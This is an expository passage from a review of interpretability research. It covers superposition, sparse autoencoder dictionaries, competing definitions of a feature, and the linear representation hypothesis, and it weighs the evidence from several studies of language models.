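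Suppose a layer has 20 neurons, and each is +1 or −1 depending on whether a person has a certain attribute. The layer can then represent about a million people, each with a different pattern. The dot product of a person's pattern with itself is 20, and with anyone else's it is at most 18, so a readout with a threshold of 19 can pick out any individual. This layer has no superposition if the features are the 20 attributes, because their directions are perpendicular, but it has an enormous amount if the features are the million individuals, as long as it represents one person at a time. The counting argument can't be used to choose between these descriptions, because it shows only that models distinguish a great many things, which they could do either way.

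### Mixed neurons as evidence

Elhage and colleagues' best reason for thinking the toy model realistic was that it matched observations of polysemantic neurons. These neurons exist, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they are more common in later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. In transformers, first-layer neurons seem extremely polysemantic. They might have to distinguish the English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans uses of "die", each of which is rare.

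These observations fit the toy model's prediction that polysemanticity is greater where features are rarer. But researchers knew most of them before they built the model, and nobody had measured how rare the features were. Polysemanticity increases with depth in one kind of network and is extreme at the very start of the other. Differences in rarity could plausibly explain both, but they could probably have explained the opposite pattern as well.

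The toy networks that compute absolute values match language models in a more specific way. Many neurons in the toy networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron appears to respond to a single feature at its strongest activations and to several features at weaker ones, a pattern researchers had already found in language models. Elhage and colleagues describe this resemblance only as suggestive.

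Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, are weak evidence for superposition, since rotated perpendicular directions and accidents of training also produce them. But superposition does imply polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a layer's neurons respond to many more features than there are neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one. So a layer in which every neuron demonstrably responded to only one feature could not be in superposition, at least as far as its neurons are concerned. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore means that the hypothesis has survived a test it could have failed.

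### Probing for features chosen in advance

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition using features they had chosen in advance. They trained probes for more than 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations. Each probe could use at most k neurons from a layer. When k is 1, the probe uses the single neuron that best predicts the feature, and raising k shows whether a small group of neurons predicts it better.

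Their main evidence concerns 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words. For each phrase, they searched for neurons that fire on it but not when either word is paired with another word. They found many neurons that seemed to do this almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to "prime factors", but in a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

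Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other things, sometimes more strongly, but these differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. Phrases suit this kind of code because only one two-word phrase can end at any position, so two of them never interfere by occurring together. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

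They checked the interpretation against the weights. In an idealised model of phrase detection in superposition, neurons have large input weights and large negative biases, which act as thresholds. The product of the two differed strikingly between roughly the first quarter of the layers, where the phrase neurons are, and the rest. This evidence is indirect, because a neuron that detected only a single two-word phrase would also need a negative bias to stay silent when just one of the words is present.

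For features of whole passages, by contrast, single neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond only to French text, or only to code in the programming language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. These results agree with the toy model's prediction that common, important features get their own neurons while rare ones share. In this case, at least, French text is clearly more common than any particular phrase.

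Gurnee and colleagues discuss reasons other than superposition why a feature might need several neurons. A probe for athletes may need several because the layer has a separate neuron for each sport. In that case, only one of the neurons fires for any given athlete, so the case can be recognised. A feature that combines several others, such as being a living female soccer player, is harder to distinguish from superposition. Neither explanation fits the "social security" neurons well, because all three fire together and each also responds to unrelated phrases.

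The larger gap is that the experiment covered only twenty-one phrases, far fewer than the neurons in a layer. It shows that mixed neurons jointly encode individual phrases, but a rotated set of perpendicular directions could also do this. The claim that the layer encodes more phrases than it has neurons is a reasonable extrapolation from the number of common phrases in the language, but Gurnee and colleagues did not count the phrases. All their models also came from one family, and they were not confident that their findings would apply to continuous features.

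### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a way to count the features in a layer. They find far more latents than the layer has dimensions, and people can interpret many of them. If the latents correspond to features the network has learned, the layer is in superposition.

An untrained network has learned nothing, so it provides a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension and used 32 of them at a time. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model:

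- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place;
- the trained model with a new random vector as input at every position, so that even the same word never had the same embedding twice.

The last version was meant to fail, since its input has no stable connection with the text.

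For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model explain them. The same model then read passages with certain tokens marked and used each explanation to predict whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while those for the version with random inputs stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the randomised versions about as well as those of the trained one. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

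The latents themselves differed between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one token or a few. A latent that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to explain, so it gets a high score even though it reveals nothing that the network has learned.

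Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why a random network should yield such latents. One is that the input may already be in superposition, which random weights preserve. If an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature values and D contains the features' directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the feature values. The other is that a random network may itself make activations look sparse. When they passed structureless noise through a small random network, an SAE could describe the output almost as sparsely as it could when the inputs were in superposition. They leave open which explanation matters more for transformers.

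Two earlier results suggest the opposite. Bricken and colleagues found in *Towards Monosemanticity* that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the first result agrees with their findings for small models. On chess, they argue that words are both rare and meaningful, so text already has a sparse structure that corresponds to concepts, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. This is plausible, but it also means that their result may be specific to language, and they tested only one family of models on one collection of text.

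Another objection is that the SAEs may have worked correctly, because a random transformer does carry information about which tokens are in its input, and the latents accurately reflect that information. Heap and colleagues accept this point, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title criticizes the metrics, which is the criticism the experiments support.

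The control therefore undermines the inference from a high average score to a network having learned the features in question. It also makes a large number of interpretable latents weaker evidence, because those latents could be token detectors. It does not affect the evidence from interventions, such as the scam-email latent that changed what Claude 3 Sonnet wrote, because a random network has no meaningful behaviour to change.

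The control isn't evidence against superposition as such, either. An untrained Pythia model gives each of about 50,000 tokens a random direction in a space with far fewer dimensions (512 in Pythia-70M). Those directions overlap only slightly, and each position holds one token, so a simple threshold can identify the token. By the definition of Prieto and colleagues, the tokens are in superposition before training begins. But the hypothesis was meant to explain what training does, so a test of it has to show both that there are more recoverable properties than dimensions and that training put them there.

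### A prediction about scaling

Outside interpretability, superposition might also explain scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as the model grows, closely following a power law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, show that superposition can produce such a power law for a wide range of data, and conclude that it "may help explain" these scaling laws.

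Since random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, the squared error from interference is proportional to 1/m. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as an error roughly inversely proportional to width, provided that superposition is strong and feature frequencies are balanced enough. This prediction is easier to refute than the existence of mixed neurons because it specifies a rate. If the part of the loss that depends on width fell at a clearly different rate in models that met these conditions, that would count against the account.

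The predicted exponent is hard to check in real models because they usually become deeper as well as wider. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width. If only the width m grows, an error proportional to 1/m falls as the parameter count to the power −0.5. If depth and width grow in proportion, the power is −0.33. Sun and colleagues trained transformers of 152 different shapes, with up to 50 million parameters, and found that the best depth grew as the parameter count to the power 0.46. Width then grows as the parameter count to the power 0.27, and the predicted error falls as the parameter count to the power −0.27. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with quite different scaling laws, depending on how the models were built.

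Other theories also predict power laws. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, which Gurnee and colleagues use to interpret their results, models learn features in order of usefulness, and larger models learn more of the rare ones. If usefulness falls at a suitable rate from one feature to the next, the loss follows a power law whether or not any features overlap. Agreement with the observed scaling laws therefore supports superposition only to the extent that it rules out accounts like this one.

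### Whether a statistical test exists

Surveys from 2026 still treat superposition in large models as a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues discuss it in a chapter on the field's "core hypotheses", next to the linear representation hypothesis. Shi and colleagues note that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, and treat superposition as a premise of the methods that try to recover them. Gurnee and colleagues were more confident in 2023, when they claimed the clearest evidence to date of superposition in full-scale language models. The positions are compatible, because Gurnee and colleagues found overlapping codes for some phrases in early layers, which does not establish how many features a whole layer represents.

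Elhage and colleagues began their list of open questions by asking whether there is a statistical test for superposition. There still seems to be no accepted test. Part of the difficulty is that m axes are always enough to describe a vector with m entries exactly, so activations can always be described without assuming more than m features. The only reason to prefer a larger set of directions is that it gives a sparser description. A test would need a baseline for how sparse a description to expect without superposition, and the experiments with random networks show that this baseline is easy to get wrong.

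*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) divides the interference that a set of directions produces under its best linear readout by the lowest average squared interference that any linear readout can achieve. This minimum is the square of a form of the Welch–Rankin bound. Random directions achieve a ratio close to 1 without any training. In seven random sets, the ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005. A ratio close to 1 is therefore not enough to show that training has found an efficient arrangement, although some researchers had taken it as a sign of one.

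Learned directions were less evenly arranged. For 24 published SAE dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from a language model, the ratio ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Borobia and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on ten layers of a model with SAEs trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy. For the copy, the ratio fell back to between 1.0038 and 1.0065 in every layer. The ratio thus detects an effect of the model's training that the interpretability scores of Heap and colleagues did not detect. The two ranges overlap slightly, so the ratio is more reliable for comparing a model with its own random copy than for judging a single dictionary.

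It does not test for superposition, however, because it takes as input a set with more directions than dimensions, and the question is whether the network uses that many. The number of latents in an SAE cannot answer this, because the experimenter chooses it. Shi and colleagues also report a warning from Korznikov and colleagues, who kept their SAEs' directions close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

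A more direct test would extend the method of Gurnee and colleagues. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 dimensions, so a list of 1,000 two-word phrases would be long enough. Researchers would choose a simple type of decoder in advance, such as a linear readout with a threshold, and check whether a single decoder of that type recovers more than 512 of the phrases from one layer. The decoder has to be simple because a powerful one could itself compute the phrases from the separate words. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the result is due to training.

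## What counts as a feature

A test with a fixed list of phrases can show whether a layer represents more of those phrases than it has dimensions, but not how many features the layer has, because somebody chose the list. To count a network's own features, researchers need a definition that determines which properties belong on the list. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions, and their paper includes three cases for testing them. First, cat and car seem to be features, while cat + car and cat − car seem to be mixtures of features. Second, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. Third, researchers have seen some features only in superposition, without a neuron of their own.

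### The three definitions of 2022

By the broadest definition, a feature is any function of the input. This admits AlphaFold's structure and every property in superposition, but only because it admits everything. Suppose a layer stores cat and car, with values x₁ and x₂, along the directions a and b. The activation vector is x₁a + x₂b, which equals

(x₁ + x₂)(a + b)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)(a − b)/2.

One could therefore say just as correctly that the layer stores cat + car and cat − car along two other directions. Elhage and colleagues object that cat and car seem to be basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and that the same features form reliably in different models, but neither point is part of the definition.

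A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. It excludes AlphaFold's structure, and Elhage and colleagues consider that a reason to reject the definition. If a chemist worked out the structure next year, it would become a feature even though the network had not changed. The definition also may not exclude cat + car, since anyone can understand "the number of cats plus the number of cars".

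People are also poor judges of whether a direction has a meaning. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who showed annotators sets of the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in the language model BERT. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

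Elhage and colleagues had the third definition in mind when they wrote their paper: a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in vision models of many sizes, above some minimum. AlphaFold's structure could qualify even if nobody understood it. Cat and car would presumably qualify but mixtures of them would not, though only larger networks could confirm this.

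In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues compare the definition to the "epsilon-delta" definitions of calculus. Every feature must have some network size at which it gets its own neuron, but that size can differ between features, so even a very large network may keep many features in superposition. They expect each feature to get a neuron eventually if features differ in importance. They admit that the definition doesn't help with features seen only in superposition, which they call the much more common case. Someone who wants to know whether a direction in today's model is a feature would have to train a larger model of unknown size and look for a neuron dedicated to it.

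They also call the definition "slightly circular" without explaining why. The circularity probably comes from the word "dedicate". A neuron that responds to cats and cars counts as dedicated to the property "cat or car" unless we already know that cat and car are separate features. The requirement of reliability partly reduces this circularity. If larger networks keep producing separate neurons for cats and for cars, and the joint neuron does not recur, that is evidence for separate features that does not depend on anyone's prior sense of what belongs together.

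Elhage and colleagues did not want to commit even to this definition. They cite Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which an imaginary class discusses the rule that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces always equals 2. A cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, so the class has to decide whether the rule is false or the hollow cube is not a polyhedron. The definition improves as the class works through such cases. This is a good reason not to settle a definition early, but Lakatos's students could count the edges of a disputed solid before agreeing on what a polyhedron was. Researchers can't do the same with the features of a layer, so they have fewer clear cases that could force them to revise a definition.

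### Later proposals

Once SAEs were in use, an obvious proposal was to define features as whatever a good dictionary finds. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough SAE might identify a network's "true features". This definition covers features in superposition, which SAEs were meant to find. It also covers AlphaFold's structure, because people can train an SAE without understanding its latents.

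The proposal also usually gives the right answer for cat and car. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, then an input contains 0.02 active features on average. The mixtures cat + car and cat − car are both non-zero whenever either a cat or a car is present, so about 0.04 of them are active on average. A penalty on activity therefore favours the unmixed pair. The proposal's weakness is that it makes "dictionaries find features" true by definition. If two dictionaries disagree, it provides no way to tell which is right.

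Defining features as the parts that give the shortest description of the activations avoids relying on a particular dictionary. The length of a description depends on both the number of directions in the dictionary and the number needed for each input. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which reducing one of these numbers increases the other. Each input to a network is a single shape, either a circle, square or triangle, coloured red, green or blue. A dictionary with a direction for each colour and each shape has six directions and uses two of them to describe a blue square, whereas a dictionary with a direction for each combination has nine and uses only one.

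An SAE's sparsity penalty is lower with a dictionary of nine colour-shape combinations than with one of three colours and three shapes. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and both have the value 1, the total activation is 2 with separate latents and about 1.41 with a combined one. In bits, however, the dictionary of six gives the shorter description overall. Specifying one of three colours and one of three shapes takes log₂3 + log₂3 ≈ 3.2 bits, the same as specifying one of nine combinations (log₂9), but the dictionary of six has fewer directions to write down. So picking the dictionary with the shortest description requires first deciding how to measure length.

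A causal definition counts an internal variable as a feature if changing its value changes the network's output in the way expected for the property it represents. This excludes properties that a probe can read from the activations but the network never uses. The definition suits AlphaFold's structure particularly well, since altering the representation of that structure should alter the predicted protein, whether or not anyone understands why.

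However, intervention alone does not distinguish the cat and car features from their mixture. Pushing the activations along a + b makes both the "cat" and "car" outputs more likely, so the mixture also has a causal role. One could require each feature to have a single, selective effect, but would then have to decide which outputs count as one effect. Superposition adds a practical difficulty, because if two features lie in opposite directions, increasing one reduces the other.

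The evidence on causal tests is mixed. Shi and colleagues report that the SAEs Korznikov and colleagues kept at or near their random starting points scored 0.73 on RAVEL, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. RAVEL tests whether one can edit a single fact without changing others. But on a more specific task, controlling which name a model predicts in sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. An intervention can therefore succeed along directions that training hardly shaped, and how strong the evidence from a success is depends on the task.

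| Definition of a feature | Separates cat and car from their mixtures? | Admits AlphaFold's structure? | Identifies features seen only in superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | No | Yes | Admits them along with everything else |
| Property people can understand | Not clearly | Not until someone understands it | Only the understandable ones |
| Gets a neuron in a large enough network | Yes, if larger networks separate them | Yes | Not in practice |
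| Latent of a dictionary | Usually | Yes | Yes, but the answer varies with the dictionary |
| Part of the shortest description | Yes, if they often occur apart | Yes | Yes, once one has fixed how to count |
| Variable with a causal role | Only with a further condition | Yes, if the network uses it | Yes, but interventions disturb other features |

### What happens as dictionaries grow

Defining features by dictionaries or short descriptions would be much more attractive if different dictionaries agreed. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Several findings suggest that SAE latents are not canonical.

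Bricken and colleagues found that a latent in a small SAE can split into several in a larger one. Their best-known example is a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Such splitting is not in itself a problem, because a larger SAE can show finer detail, as a larger-scale map shows more streets.

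But splitting can also occur when there are no finer features to find. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, considered data with only two underlying features, drawn from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two, for almost any reasonable weight on the penalty. In the language model GPT-2 small, they found that a two-valued property of a name's position in the sentence was spread over at least ten latents. These latents were active on small, mostly separate groups of sentences, and the groupings had no apparent meaning.

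In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a related problem they call absorption. A latent for a general property can fail to activate on some inputs that have the property, because a more specific latent activates instead. Shi and colleagues give a minimal version, illustrated here with words that start with S. Let "starts with S" have the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" the direction (0, 1). The word "sun" then produces the activation vector (1, 0), and "short" produces (1, 1), because it has both properties.

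| Word | Activation vector | Latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Total | Latents along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| short | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly. The second has a lower penalty because its "short" latent also encodes that the word starts with S. Its "starts with S" latent computes the first coordinate minus the second, so it is active on "sun" but not on "short". Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate this latent would not see that it misses "short".

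In Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's small language models, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S. They compared it with a linear probe for the same property, and its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word was active. To test whether this second latent carried the information about the first letter, they set it to zero. The model's score for S, relative to the average score for wrong letters, fell by more than 6. Removing any other latent changed this difference by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, so that latent had been carrying the first-letter information.

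This is strong evidence for absorption in one case. Across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues measured average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Those rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and cover only the first letters of words.

### Latents that break down into others

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE improves a smaller SAE's reconstructions, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked, whereas worse reconstructions mean that it duplicates information already there. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and also used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

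Latents in the larger GPT-2 SAE that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one were usually new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The larger of the two smallest SAEs had 657 such latents, and adding them all to the smaller one reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information entirely, as well as describing some things too coarsely.

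"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be broken into smaller parts. It trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of a large SAE's 49,152 latents instead of on a network's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on the network's activations, which suggests that large SAEs contain combinations of what small ones find separately.

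The experiment is weaker evidence against atomic features than it appears. The decompositions explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may lie in the remaining 45%. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE analyses only the dictionary's directions and does not test the network's activations or the effects of interventions. Einstein's direction might also be close to those for scientists and Germany because these concepts often occur together in text. In the toy networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on real text, words that tend to occur together ended up with neighbouring directions, although each word was a separate feature by construction. A meta-SAE could therefore find shared parts even in a cluster of separate features.

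### Dictionaries that differ by chance

If an SAE's latents are the network's own features, the random weights it starts with should not affect which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M by training two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They varied only the random seed for the initial weights.

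The latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a unique latent in the other to maximise the average similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the weights that read the activations and once on the weights that reconstruct them. A latent counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with an SAE of about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

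As more SAEs were trained from different seeds, the share of an SAE's latents with no counterpart in any of the others fell only slowly. With nine seeds, it was still about 35%. Many of these latents were less interpretable than the shared ones, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Each run thus seems to leave out some interpretable latents that appear in another.

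Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement between SAEs of the same size, with 94% of latents having a close match. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the earlier SAEs being smaller and using an L1 penalty, while their own kept a fixed number of the most active latents on each input. They confirmed that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell when SAEs had more latents or more of them were active on each input.

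Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, so agreement between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting point. Some of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds may matter little. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Together, they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run, as if the same information had been described along different axes.

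### From unstable dictionaries to "no canonical features"

One could conclude from these findings that a network has no canonical features at all. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. If a network has canonical features, there is a unique and complete list of atomic ones.
2. If there is such a list, a large enough dictionary that describes the activations accurately and sparsely will find it.
3. Dictionaries of this kind differ with their size and seed, and the latents of large ones often break down into others.
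4. So there is no such list.

Neither group goes this far. Leask and colleagues write that they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully decomposes activation space, but that researchers should not treat it as a universal list of the features a model uses. Both conclusions are about SAEs, and extending them to networks requires the second premise.

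The most direct reply is that the second premise is false because the training objective rewards the wrong thing. In the examples with coloured shapes and with the word "short", there is a definite list of features, but the penalty is lower for a different one. The absorption example has two perpendicular directions in two dimensions, so the error can occur without superposition. A smaller dictionary does not fix this, because a dictionary with too few latents reduces its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together.

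SAEs can miss almost all the true features even when a correct dictionary exists. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, generated sparse data from them and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A closely related type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Paulo and Belrose found TopK to be less consistent across seeds, so agreement between runs is not a reliable guide to accuracy. If the objective favours absorption, every run could also learn the same absorbed latents.

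This reply defeats the argument as stated, but it gives no reason to believe that canonical features exist. It could also become an excuse, since one can blame the objective for any disagreement between dictionaries. To be convincing, it needs a theory that makes falsifiable predictions about what dictionaries should find if canonical features exist.

### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation vector is exactly Az, where the columns of A are M directions and z is a list of M feature values. At most K of the values are non-zero on any input, and none is negative. The paper also assumes that the directions are spread out enough that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. It calls M the dictionary size and K the description length.

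The uniqueness theorem needs one more condition, called richness. For every set of K features, there must be inputs on which only those features are active, and their values across those inputs must not satisfy any fixed linear relationship. If this holds, every dictionary that describes the activations exactly has a description length of at least K. Such a dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. One with the same size and description length as the original must be identical to it, except possibly in the order of its directions.

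Someone who often sees a tree next to a pavement might invent a single word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would then need that word plus another that removes the pavement. Separate words for the tree and the pavement are better when the two also occur apart.

Richness is a demanding condition, and the troublesome examples all violate it. In the example with coloured shapes, no picture is both red and blue, and the colours never vary in intensity. If the intensity did vary, a single "blue square" latent could not reproduce a faint blue combined with a strong square. Similarly, every input with the property "is the word *short*" also has the property "starts with S". The theorem also leaves open whether a larger dictionary could describe the activations equally well with K directions at a time, which matters in practice because nobody knows M.

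Peng and colleagues use a second theorem to explain why real dictionaries differ. If a dictionary has fewer than M latents, a suitable sparsity and an error close to the lowest possible, it should contain the most common atomic features in its training data. A larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones. This theorem replaces richness with the milder condition that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. A third theorem extends the result, with an adjustment, to hierarchies in which a specific feature never occurs without a general one.

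The hierarchy result is a reply to the argument from splitting. If "mammal" and "dog" are both features, a small dictionary may contain only the general one and a medium-sized dictionary only specific ones, but a large enough dictionary should contain both. As the dictionary grows, the general feature should disappear and then return. Its return would be unexpected if larger dictionaries simply divided the same material more finely.

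Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They report three main results:

- About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every one of the five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
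- In hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases a general feature was harder to find in medium-sized SAEs and then easier again in larger ones.

The return of general features is the most informative result, because it was a surprising prediction and the alternative account gives no reason to expect it. The 70% is harder to interpret. In the ideal version of the theory, all of a small dictionary's features should persist, so the 30% that don't must be due to imperfect training, poorly chosen sparsity or an error in the assumptions. The features that persist could also reflect the structure of the text more than anything the network has learned, as results from SAEs trained on random networks suggest.

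The results also only partly fit those of Paulo and Belrose. In their experiment, the latents that recurred in all nine SAEs tended to be frequently active, as expected from the theory, but so were a significant number of the unmatched latents. The theory may still be right about a common core of features but wrong or incomplete about the rest.

### What identifiability theory allows

The uniqueness theorem is a result in identifiability theory, the study of when data determine the hidden quantities behind them. If the feature values are unrestricted, activations never determine the directions, because one can always mix the directions and adjust the values to compensate, as with cat and car. A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a dictionary has the right directions. Sparsity can remove this ambiguity, but only if the features also meet conditions on how they vary and co-occur.

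Similar positive results exist for SAEs. Chen and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, proved that a modified SAE recovers the features if the activations come from a particular statistical model. For ordinary SAEs, Cui and colleagues calculated the best possible solutions in certain settings and found that they match the true features only when the features are extremely sparse. Shi and colleagues warn that applying a positive theorem to a real network requires checking its assumptions, or proving that small violations do no harm. Finding a latent with a recognisable meaning does not show that the assumptions hold or that small violations are harmless.

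Features may be easier to identify if researchers can choose the inputs instead of only observing. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Liu for functions that add up the responses of many hidden units, each of which depends on the input along one direction. Someone who can choose the inputs and measure the outputs can recover these directions, even if there are more directions than dimensions and the measurements are noisy. Dictionary learning normally starts from a fixed sample of activations, so it lacks this advantage.

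All these results concern the directions behind one set of activations, but the 2022 definition also relied on different networks forming the same features. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) describes the related problem of whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that can be translated into each other. Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents" gives a first answer, with conditions that guarantee a translation exists even if they hold only approximately. If trained networks met such conditions, the theory would explain why they share concepts, although each network could still store a concept in its own way.

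## Features that are not single directions

The uniqueness theorem for atomic features assumes that every feature has one direction and that the contributions of different features are added together. Both assumptions belong to the linear representation hypothesis, which the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* calls "widely believed folk wisdom". The speaker soon turned from asking whether the hypothesis was true to asking what it meant, and counted at least three distinct things that researchers had studied under that name.

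### Three claims under one name

Three claims about linearity are easy to run together:

- **Additivity.** The activation vector is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature.
- **One-dimensionality.** Each feature contributes along a single direction, whatever its value.
- **Linear readability.** A linear probe can recover the feature's value from the activations.

The two features stored in one dimension as x₁ − x₂ satisfy the first two claims but not the third, because no linear decoder can recover either feature accurately.

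A feature can need more than one dimension. Suppose a layer represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle in a plane, and adds the day's point to its representations of other features. The contributions still add, but the day needs two coordinates. A linear probe can recover both coordinates exactly. However, a linear probe for the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, has an R² of at most 0.66, because the number jumps from 7 back to 1 between two neighbouring days on the circle.

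Additivity can also fail on its own. Suppose a layer stores two features as (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). A linear probe can read each feature from its own coordinate. But when both features equal 1, the vector is (1, 1, 1), whereas the vectors for each feature alone, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), add up to (1, 1, 0).

| Code | Do contributions add? | One direction per feature? | Can a linear probe read the values? |
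|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ in one dimension | Yes | Yes | No |
| Day of the week on a circle | Yes | No | The two coordinates, but not the day number |
| (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) | No | Yes, when a feature occurs alone | Yes |

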